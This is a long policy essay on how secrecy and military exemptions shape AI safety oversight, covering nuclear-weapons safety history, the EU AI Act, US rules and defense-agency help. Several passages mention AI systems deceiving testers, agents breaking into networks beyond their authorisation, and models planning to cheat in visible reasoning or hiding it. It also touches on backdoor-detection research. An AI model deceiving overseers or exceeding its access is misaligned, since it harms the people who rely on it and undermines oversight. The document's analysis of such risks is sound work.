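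Losing a clearance often ends an intelligence officer's career. The law forbids agencies to revoke one in retaliation for a complaint, and since 2018 it has protected intelligence contractors' employees too. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board couldn't second-guess the executive branch's decision to deny or revoke a clearance, and courts have mostly followed that ruling since. So the officer has to seek help from the branch she is complaining about.

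Some people will belong to both groups. If a safety researcher at an AI company learns in an NSA briefing that the company's model deceives its testers, she can't tell the Illinois attorney general what she heard. She can report the company's unclassified tests if they show the same thing, but not that the NSA found it too. Most people in that position would probably talk to a lawyer first, and many would then decide to keep quiet.

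### How long it took to make nuclear weapons safer

Defenders of secret oversight reply that a few cleared inspectors may see more than the public could. The history of American nuclear weapons is probably the best test of this claim, because safety engineers had excellent access and the public had almost none.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Several safety devices on one of them failed or activated as it fell. In 1969, Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. His memo became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through a FOIA request for his book *Command and Control*.

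In 1968, the Pentagon required that the chance of an accident such as a crash or fire setting off a nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million. Sandia's engineers then burned and crushed weapon parts. They found that a charred circuit board could conduct electricity in unexpected places, so current might bypass the safety switches that many older bombs depended on.

By the early 1970s, the engineers' solution was to put the parts that set off the weapon behind a "strong link", a switch that blocks electricity in an accident and lets it through only after receiving a unique signal. They paired it with a "weak link", a part that heat destroys early in a fire, so that the weapon becomes a dud before the strong link can fail.

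Installing it in the bombs took much longer. In November 1974, Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that the older bombs needed to be modified or kept off aircraft kept ready for war. Bob Peurifoy, the engineer behind much of this effort, kept pressing for years. The Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons and doubted that the danger was that great. The first bomb with the new system entered service in 1977. At the beginning of 1990, only slightly more than half the stockpile had it.

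Congress also heard warnings in private. In 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons burned for hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. In 1988, Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing that the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl, because the fire might have spread plutonium over a large area. After his testimony, the short-range missiles that worried him stayed on bombers that were ready to take off.

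In May 1990, the *Washington Post* reported on the safety problems. Within weeks, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off those bombers. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with clearances, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the whole stockpile. Their unclassified report, published that December, is the source of the figure of slightly more than half. The physicists also questioned the design of the Navy's newest missile, whose warheads sat close to rocket fuel and used an explosive that was easier to set off by accident, but the Navy kept the design.

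Insiders found the main dangers and designed the solution, using tests that no outsider could have run, such as charring a bomb's circuit board to see what happened. The press and the physicists mostly added pressure. The end of the Cold War also helped. By 1990 the Air Force had less reason to keep dangerous weapons ready, so Cheney might have acted without that pressure. But the missiles came off the bombers 16 years after Fowler's letter and about two weeks after the newspaper story.

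Privileged access also helps in AI testing. In CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI and Anthropic say that government researchers with access to their models discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities. If the Associated Press's source is right, intelligence agencies also used Mythos to find vulnerabilities in systems that outside testers could be imprisoned for probing.

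This is a good argument for letting cleared inspectors look, but a much weaker one for keeping their conclusions from everyone else. Although Peurifoy knew more about the danger than almost anyone in the country, for years he could not get the Air Force to spend the money. Cleared outsiders like Drell's panel might do the same job for AI, but the panel was effective largely because Congress had asked for its report and the panel published it.

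### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

The Pentagon's limit of one in a million gave the engineers a standard to hold the Air Force to. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers are helping to get rid of such standards. They think talk of an arms race with China and of "existential" risks from AI has let the companies decide how much danger is acceptable when the military uses their products.

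In older fields, regulators and engineers settle how much risk society will accept, then require evidence that a system meets the limit. Khlaaf and West trace this to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought technical experts should estimate the risks and a democracy should decide which ones to take. One common scale sets limits ranging from one failure in every 10 times a system is needed to one in every 10,000.

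AI companies' safety frameworks rarely say how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company stopped, even when they promise to keep a model from causing a "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and West also object to testing models on general puzzles or by asking them for harmful answers. They argue that the military should test whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job, such as translating intercepted messages in Arabic, just as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. They criticize a Pentagon group, Task Force Lima, for looking at models' general capabilities instead. The Pentagon followed the task force with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and published little about the unit's testing methods.

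Secrecy makes this worse, they say, because company confidentiality hides how developers built the model and classification hides how the military uses it. A soldier might trust a system because it passed an impressive-sounding test that had nothing to do with his task, and nobody outside could point that out.

The argument about mismatched tests is convincing. A model that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas may still misread a map. Khlaaf and West show that the companies' frameworks fall short of the old standards, but they don't show that the Pentagon has repealed those standards, and military safety rules are still in force. They also treat a model's escape from human control as speculation, which seemed more reasonable in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A test for whether a model will attack other people's computers is now an ordinary safety test, even if the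 result is weak evidence of how reliable the model would be in battle.

Their history is also too flattering. They say democratic deliberation largely set the old thresholds, but Pentagon officials set the nuclear-weapon limit themselves, and most Americans never heard of it. The limit was strict despite Cold War secrecy, but that secrecy made it easier for the Air Force to fall short of it for two decades.

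Even so, the number became useful once outsiders learned it. Drell's panel could tell Congress and the public what share of the weapons fell short, and the Air Force had to explain why. Nobody can do that with the NSA's threshold for frontier models while it is secret. If the agency raised the threshold next year to let a delayed model through, only a few officials and perhaps some members of the intelligence committees would know.

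## Which AI laws exempt military and national-security uses?

The NSA's threshold for frontier models is secret, but it is still a rule. Legislators in Europe and the United States have left many military and intelligence uses of AI out of their main AI laws. The people who make or use an excluded system have no duties under the law that excludes it, even if everything about the system is public. Classification only hides information, so a secret system may still have to meet strict requirements.

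### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control, and places few requirements on most others.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) treat a private company as exempt when it runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency. By the same logic, a defense ministry that uses AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs probably isn't exempt. The guidelines aren't binding,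 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The word "exclusively" matters because most AI products have several uses. Legislators explained it in one of the Act's recitals, the paragraphs before the articles that help judges interpret them. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 24* leads to these results:

- If a company sells a targeting system only to armies, and they use it only for military purposes, the Act doesn't apply.
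- If an army lends that system to the police, even temporarily, the police must make sure it complies with the Act.
- If a company sells facial recognition to both police forces and intelligence agencies, the company must comply, but the agencies can use the product for national security without following the Act.
- If an army buys an ordinary civilian product, the seller keeps its duties, but the army's military use is exempt.

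The exemption depends on how a system is used, so a company can't exempt a civilian product from the Act by finding a military customer. An army can use a system designed for hospitals without following the Act, but a system designed for war loses its exemption when the police use it to investigate burglaries. The European Commission's website is therefore misleading when it says the exemption is for systems "exclusively designed" for military, defense or national-security purposes.

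Police could find it difficult to reuse a military system legally. Its maker never had to write the technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk civilian systems, and may be unable to share any documentation it has because the army classified it. The police would then have to give up the system or argue that their work counts as national security.

### How national security got into the exclusion

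The EU AI Act's exclusion is based on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". But the Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The exemption for national security was added later that year, while Slovenia was chairing the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws.

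The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that Slovenia's justification left important cases unclear. It asked whether the exemption would cover a product that a company built on its own initiative and marketed only to militaries, and asked about military work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping.

The governments adopted their position on December 6, 2022, and Parliament its own on June 14, 2023, according to European Sources Online. Parliament wanted to keep the narrower, military exemption. Nathalie Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the law's scope was one of several points on which compromise proved difficult. The governments got most of what they wanted in the December 2023 deal. The exclusion covers national security and applies to private companies, including the one ECNL asked about. In return, Parliament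 got the word "exclusively", which the governments' version had lacked.

In recital 24 of the EU AI Act, governments justified the exemption by arguing that international law is the better way to regulate lethal force, that the EU treaty leaves national security to them, and that security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

The argument from international law is convincing for weapons, because the laws of war already govern whom an army may attack. It is much less convincing for an intelligence agency's watch list, which is usually unrelated to armed conflict.

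The argument from operational needs is harder to judge. Spy agencies and border forces can't list their tools in a public register, so the Act puts border systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. Legislators could have done the same for intelligence agencies. Governments might reply that even a confidential register would reveal their spies' capabilities to officials from other countries. That is a reason to keep such reports inside each country, but it doesn't explain why the agencies should have no duties under the Act at all.

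In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society groups fear governments will invoke the exclusion for work that isn't really national security, such as managing borders. This is easier because EU countries have no shared definition of national security. She cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that several European governments used to break into phones, as a bad precedent for avoiding EU oversight. The scandal makes this fear reasonable, but it predates the AI Act, so it isn't evidence of how governments are using the new exclusion.

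### Would EU judges accept such a broad exclusion?

On October 6, 2020, the Court of Justice decided two cases about governments that had cited national security to avoid EU privacy law. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that made phone and internet companies give intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies store such data.

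The court rejected the governments' argument that EU law didn't apply because national security was their own responsibility. A government may decide how to protect its security, but calling a measure national security does not by itself exempt it from EU law. EU privacy law applied in both cases because the rules required private companies to handle data in certain ways. It would not have applied if the agencies had intercepted the communications themselves without requiring the companies to do anything.

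Even so, in *La Quadrature* the court allowed governments to order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time if the country faced a serious threat. The threat had to be real and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body had to be able to review the order.

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion goes against these rulings because it exempts private companies too. In her view, the court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which includes the treaties and outranks ordinary laws like the AI Act. The court might one day agree, but its decision about private companies depended heavily on privacy legislation that already covered them. In the AI Act, legislators chose not to cover companies when they work only on national security. It is much harder for a court to extend a law to companies that legislators left out than to stop a government from ignoring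 a law that applies.

The rulings will probably matter more for how they define national security. The court said it means protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilize a country. It treated ordinary crime, even serious crime, as public security, which EU law covers. The European Commission also points to later rulings that road safety and the administration of justice aren't national security. Under this definition, a border force would have trouble showing that all its work is national security.

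The distinction is hard to apply in advance. Vogiatzoglou notes that a developer selling a system can't know whether a threat will be serious and foreseeable when someone uses it. Cyberattacks can threaten both national and public security, and EU law already regulates cybersecurity. A government therefore can't assume that every test of a model's hacking ability is outside EU law.

EU privacy law can still apply to how an intelligence agency gets personal data from internet providers, even if the agency uses the data to train an exempt system. But that law protects personal data, so it wouldn't require anyone to test whether the system was accurate or safe.

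### One model and three customers

Suppose a developer trains a very capable general-purpose model and builds three products on it. It sells one to a hospital for spotting suspicious chest scans, one to a border police force for judging which travelers pose a security risk, and one to a defense ministry for planning air operations.

The dates come from amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026. The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to begin that August, but did not change Article 2(3).

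| | Hospital | Border police | Defense ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's duties | Human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs | The same, plus registration and an assessment of the effect on people's rights | None |
| Developer's duties for the product | All high-risk requirements | All high-risk requirements | None if it sells the product only for military use |
| High-risk rules begin | August 2, 2028 | December 2, 2027 | Never |
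| Who supervises the developer | A national authority | The EU's AI Office | Nobody |

The high-risk requirements include managing risks, documenting how the product works, and showing that it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The hospital's product has the later date because it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment anyway. A national authority supervises the police, even though the AI Office supervises their supplier.

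The developer and the police have until August 2, 2030, to comply with some of these duties if the developer puts the border product on the market before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design. The ban on predicting crimes purely from someone's personality or profile has applied since February 2025, so the police can't use the product for that in the meantime.

If the hospital instead bought a general assistant and decided on its own to use it on scans, it would take on the developer's duties for that use. Under the 2026 amendments, the developer would have to give the hospital its technical documentation, tell it about known ways the system fails, and let it run tests. The developer could avoid these obligations by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Because the defense ministry's use is exempt, it has no such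 legal right to information and would have to ask for it in its contract, which could make its job harder.

A developer that sells to both civilian and defense customers can supply the defense ministry with the version that complies with the Act. It needs another version only if the ministry wants something the Act's requirements would prevent. Vogiatzoglou therefore goes too far in thinking that such developers will have to make at least two versions, one that complies and one that doesn't.

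#### Do the Commission's powers survive the military sale?

The duties in the table apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as the scan reader. *Top 10 impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act has a separate chapter for the general-purpose models inside those products. That chapter has applied since August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the 2026 amendments didn't delay it.

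The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines for developers. The developer must also protect the model from theft.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model if this information isn't enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The office can hire independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026,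 and the amendments left them unchanged.

If a developer sells an AI model to a defense ministry and sells products built on it to a hospital and the police, the European Commission's powers over the model very probably survive the military sale. The military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers AI "systems" and doesn't mention models. The same article's exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release mention both, so the legislators could have exempted models here too. The developer has also put the model on the civilian market by selling products built on it. If a military sale ended the Commission's powers, any developer could escape supervision by selling one copy to an army. No court has ruled on this.

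The Commission would have much more trouble learning what the ministry does with the model. Article 2(3) also protects member states' competence over national security, and an EU treaty lets governments withhold information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. The AI Office could test the commercial model for hacking ability, but it probably couldn't demand the ministry's prompts or a copy that the ministry had retrained on classified data.

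Suppose the ministry is using the model, and the model breaks into a network that nobody told it to access. The developer must report serious incidents involving its model, but the ministry might classify the event and argue that it happened in an exempt system. The AI Office might then never learn of a flaw that also affects the hospital. The developer could look for the same flaw in its civilian version and report what it found there.

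A model that a developer built and sold only for military use would be a less clear-cut case. The Act's wording still seems to cover it, because selling to a ministry is a commercial sale, but a government would have a better argument that the Commission was interfering with national security.

AI Office officials must protect trade secrets and information that bears on public or national security, so an EU evaluation could remain as confidential as an American one. But the grounds for an EU evaluation are public, unlike the threshold under EO 14409, and the developer can challenge a fine in court. The published rules are still vague in places. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate access" that developers are asked to give outside evaluators. RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is their regulator.

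### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defense entirely. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law, including human rights law. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and the United States, Canada and Japan also helped negotiate the convention.

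According to Verfassungsblog, this exemption is especially hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which the same organization oversees, has no general exemption for national security. European countries therefore still have to respect human rights when their intelligence agencies use AI. People can enforce this at the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2021 found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But that judgment came eight years after the first complaint. The court also can't act until somebody complains, which is unlikely if the use of AI was secret.

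### American federal rules

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Its federal AI rules are mostly instructions from the White House to government agencies, and those for civilian agencies exempt "national security systems".

American law defines national-security systems largely by what they do. They include computer systems used for intelligence, for commanding troops, or as part of a weapon, but not ordinary payroll or personnel software. A system also qualifies if the government has to protect it at all times under the procedures for classified information. Classification alone can therefore take a system out of the civilian rules in the United States, whereas secrecy has no effect on whether a system is exempt in the EU.

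Before the Biden administration issued separate rules for national security systems, writers at Just Security warned that the definition of these systems was extremely broad in practice. They thought it might cover immigration enforcement and domestic surveillance as well as military targeting. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security do both security work and ordinary law enforcement, so the same software could be under either set of rules depending on how officials describe it. The writers wanted agencies to record why they called something a national security system, and other officials to check those reasons.

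A presidential memorandum and an accompanying framework set out the separate rules in October 2024. The framework banned some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For other uses that could seriously harm people, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system before using it, though senior officials could grant waivers. Agencies also had to keep yearly inventories of these uses. The framework was public, so outsiders could at least see the rules that applied to secret systems.

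The framework's legal position has been uncertain since the change of president. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had called for the memorandum. He didn't revoke the memorandum then, but three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under the old order. The White House's replacement rules for civilian agencies, issued that April, also left out national security systems. No statute has ever backed the framework, so if the president withdraws it, no other AI rules automatically take its place.

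### What developers can black out under state law

The California and New York laws regulate AI developers and don't directly regulate the armed forces or intelligence agencies. They address national security mainly by letting developers withhold information.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. As with Illinois's audit reports, developers can redact what they must to protect national security, among other things, but they have to describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, was amended to bring it closer to California's law and now allows similar redactions.

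These redactions limit what people can read but don't change what the developer has to do. For example, a developer that withholds its test for bioweapons risk must still assess that risk. But the developer first decides what would harm national security, even though it may know less about this than the government and has a commercial reason to hide embarrassing results. The state can enforce the law, but officials would have to suspect a particular redaction before investigating it.

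SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so a developer doesn't have to plan for what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could therefore override a state duty to publish, and the public might not know, because the contract might be secret too.

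### Exempt but public, regulated but secret

The EU's rules show how little exclusion and secrecy have to do with each other:

| | Mostly public | Mostly secret |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the AI Act | A hospital's scan reader | A border force's system for assessing travelers |
| Exempt | Drone software that its maker advertises to armies | An intelligence agency's model on a classified network |

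The AI Act wouldn't require a company to test its military drone software, even if the company demonstrated the software at an arms fair and published every test result it had. Publishing more information would help outsiders spot problems but wouldn't oblige the company to fix them. Only legislators can create that duty, by narrowing the Act's military exclusion or passing a separate law on military AI.

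The border force's system, by contrast, must meet the high-risk requirements, but its details go into the closed part of the EU's database. If the force developed the system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance can read them. A traveler whom the system wrongly flags might never find out why, but these inspectors, who are outside the force, can order it to fix the system or stop using it.

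American agencies sometimes disclose very little about a system even when they publish documents about it. For example, the FBI uses AI to help score tips from the public. It published a privacy assessment of the system that handles those tips, but according to Just Security, the assessment didn't mention AI.

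## What can defense agencies offer AI safety?

Agencies that AI laws exempt can still help make AI safer. Much of their help doesn't have to be secret, and civilian bodies could supply some of it themselves:

| What agencies offer | Does it need classification? | Could a civilian body supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weapons | Yes for the details, often not for a tool based on them | Partly |
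| Knowledge of foreign spies and hackers | Yes for the sources, often not for a warning | Mostly not |
| Skilled cyber testers | Only for secret methods or targets | Yes, if it can pay them |
| Secure computers and buildings | Only for classified tests | Partly |
| Research money | No | Yes |
| Protection against state spies | Sometimes | Only the simpler parts |
| Legal powers | No | Yes |
| Political attention | No | Yes |

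### What companies can't find out for themselves

An AI company can hire virologists and retired hackers, but it can't lawfully obtain on its own the classified information that defense agencies hold, such as bomb designs and messages the NSA intercepts from foreign hacking units. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that governments need this knowledge to prepare for hostile uses of AI that no company would think of. For example, an enemy could train a model on its own military data, or download an open model and train away its safeguards.

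They want testers to build such models and push them to do harm to find out how dangerous the models would be, much as vaccine researchers work with deadly viruses. Companies have little reason to do this because it probably wouldn't make money, and they lack the intelligence reports that show what an enemy might try.

This is a good argument for keeping some tests secret, but a civilian agency could still be in charge. Zelikow and colleagues were reluctant to take the lead away from the civilian institutes in Britain and the United States. They point out that AI researchers come from many countries, and that enough of them have to believe the work makes more than one country safer. Security rules, such as those on arms exports, also make it harder to work with allies.

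They admitted that in late 2024 governments had neither the technical teams nor the computers for this work, and that a handful of companies had most of the expertise. Their essay therefore describes what agencies could contribute, and is not evidence that any agency has done so.

Good cyber testers are easier to find outside the intelligence agencies. UK AISI belongs to a civilian department, and it could still work with its American counterpart to assess Kimi K3's hacking ability. AI companies learn about foreign hackers who misuse their products, but they can't watch someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Intelligence agencies may be the only ones who notice that person before an attack.

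### A nuclear filter built without sharing secrets

The best-documented example of a security agency helping with AI safety is a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The NNSA is part of the civilian Energy Department, so a government can use its weapons secrets for AI safety without putting AI safety under its defense ministry.

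In April 2024, staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models, or trying to make them misbehave, to find out whether someone could use them to help develop a nuclear weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

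After a year of testing, the NNSA and the company started on the filter. Anthropic describes how they did it:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, leaving out anything too secret for Anthropic's team to read.
2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.
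3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some dangerous and some harmless.
4. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
5. Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the test.

The collaboration did not require the NNSA to reveal its secrets or Anthropic to hand over its customers' conversations. A chemist or programmer at Anthropic could work on the result without a security clearance.

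The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Anthropic's percentages imply that about 73% of them were dangerous. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been dangerous and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the dangerous ones.

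Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 44% chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. But a 1% error rate would matter a great deal in real use, because very few conversations about nuclear energy are dangerous. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 were. The classifier would catch about 95 of them and flag 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

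The classifier did make such mistakes once Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well in practice but gives no error rate for real conversations, and no outsider has confirmed the claim.

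Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier protects anyone. She argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, it has none to give away. This is a fair objection to the claim that the classifier stops leaks, but a capable model might work out part of a secret from public information, as Howard Morland did for his hydrogen bomb article. The classifier can also alert the company to a customer trying to build a weapon, even if Claude's answers are useless. Nobody has shown how often either happens, so the benefit is still mostly inferred.

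Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters. Those developers would benefit from the NNSA's knowledge without having access to it, although outsiders still couldn't check whether the NNSA's list was good.

### Joint testing and secure computers

In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce brought together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA, and the National Institutes of Health. A civilian testing center could then ask the Energy Department about nuclear weapons and the NSA about hacking, without hiring its own experts.

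The TRAINS taskforce continued after the change of president and was still growing in May 2026. But it has apparently published no test results under its own name, so outsiders can't tell whether its members found anything that CAISI would have missed. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 let the NSA decide which models count as covered frontier models, which made CAISI less important.

The value of secure computers to AI safety is harder to judge, because agencies also need them for their own work. Zelikow and colleagues hoped that the Energy Department's Oak Ridge and Livermore national laboratories would build up computing for testing dangerous models. Private companies also supply some secure computing. Anthropic, for example, used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business for the NNSA project.

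The intelligence agencies have little computing power to spare, so for now they can offer secure rooms more readily than computers. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that they lack enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and other companies. Anthropic's Mythos also runs on older chips, which reportedly made it the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks. The White House approved $9 billion for new AI chips, but Congress still had to agree.

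### How much money is there?

The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year at an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Both are in civilian departments, so the British budget shows that a government can pay for serious AI testing without giving the job to its military. More money wouldn't solve the American center's trouble keeping leaders. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

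The Pentagon has far more to spend than CAISSI. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to help the military use generative AI (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). One of these contracts, if fully spent, would cover CAISSI's budget for 20 years. The Pentagon's 2025 budget request included about $1.8 billion for AI, or 180 times CAISSI's annual budget. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

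These comparisons don't show that the Pentagon spends more on AI safety than CAISSI does, because most of the Pentagon's money is for using AI and the headline figures don't list testing separately. A drone program may pay for tests of whether the drone hits the right target, but those tests won't necessarily help show whether a chatbot deceives its users.

A small share of defense spending could greatly expand AI safety research. If Congress moved 1% of that $1.8 billion in defense funding to CAISSI, the center's budget would almost triple. The transfer wouldn't require officials to classify anything, and CAISSI could fund university research as well as its own tests.

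### Spies, legal powers and attention from the top

Government help is easier to justify against state spies than against ordinary thieves. RAND thought companies couldn't, on their own, protect model weights from the most capable states. Zelikow and colleagues add that governments know how to vet people and, "on their good days," how to run complex counterintelligence investigations. These investigations may depend on a secret source inside a foreign agency. But the government can often warn a company that someone is trying to steal its weights without saying how it found out, and a civilian agency can pass the warning on.

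Legal powers don't depend on secrecy. Zelikow and colleagues would rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry to meet national defense needs. They claim that Title III of the act would let the president force companies to join a partnership. That seems doubtful, since Title III mainly lets the government buy, lend and invest. Other parts of the act, which they also cite, let the president give government orders priority and demand information from companies.

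A civilian department can also require AI developers to report on their models. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests to the Commerce Department. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, but nothing had stopped Commerce from collecting the reports before then. The EU gave its AI Office similar powers by law.

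Political attention may be the most valuable thing national security brings. Presidents listen to intelligence chiefs, and legislators who dislike regulation may still vote for defense. But public warnings get attention too. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. Leicht's *Locked Down* traces the administration's interest in AI and cybersecurity partly to small banks, which took their worries to the treasury secretary. Neither the engineer nor the banks needed classified information. If officials had classified the engineer's warning, fewer people would have heard it.

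### Would the military pay for alignment research?

Commercial developers have some reason to make their models trustworthy, but they are also racing to release them. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington defense think tank, argues that the military should pay for alignment research that this race leaves undone. According to the paper, armies couldn't use AI for difficult work until recently because the models weren't capable enough, but as models improve, the main obstacle will be whether commanders can trust them.

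The paper distinguishes a misaligned model from an unreliable one. An unreliable targeting system picks wrong targets by mistake, and a more capable version should make fewer mistakes. But a misaligned system has learned to aim at the wrong kind of thing, and a more capable version may only get better at hitting it. Ordinary tests can miss misalignment because the wrong goal may produce the right behavior until conditions change. War often brings unfamiliar conditions, and enemies try to create more of them.

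Military work also complicates the usual way of training chatbots. Developers try to make them honest and helpful, but an intelligence agency needs a model that withholds secrets from people without clearances and sometimes helps to deceive an enemy. The model must do this without starting to deceive its own operators. Defense agencies therefore have a strong interest in research on this problem, which would also benefit civilian users.

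Defense agencies have already paid for research related to AI safety, most of it unclassified. The Pentagon's DARPA funded defenses against images and other inputs designed to fool AI systems, and the researchers publicly released their testing tools in 2021. Another DARPA program studied how to make an algorithm's choices in battlefield medicine match those of people commanders trust. Since 2019, the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, has funded ways to detect hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. NIST ran the tests for that program and published the results on a leaderboard.

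This is good evidence that security agencies can fund useful AI research in the open, but weaker evidence that they have worked on loss of control. The programs on fooled models and hidden triggers mainly address enemies tampering with an AI system, and much of the early work used image classifiers far simpler than today's models. CNAS points out that some of the same tools may catch a model that has become deceptive without tampering, but researchers still have to show that they do.

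Defense money could also make alignment worse. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can sometimes see them planning to cheat. CNAS warns that if agencies refuse to buy any model whose reasoning shows this, developers may train the reasoning to look innocent instead of training the model to behave. To avoid this, agencies would need buyers who understand alignment research, and CNAS recommends hiring them.

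The Pentagon seems to be in more of a hurry than CNAS. Its January 2026 AI strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A general could accept that trade for software that drafts memos, but it would be reckless for a model that controls other software or chooses targets, unless there is good evidence of how imperfect the alignment is.

CNAS has a stake in this argument too, because Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the paper. But the paper's reasons don't depend on accepting that AI could wipe out humanity, since software that an army can't rely on is already a military problem.

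### When a company and the Pentagon fall out

Companies can't count on defense agencies' help, because the agencies are also customers that want to use the models in war. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, the government ordered all agencies to stop using the company's technology (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms with suspected ties to an enemy.

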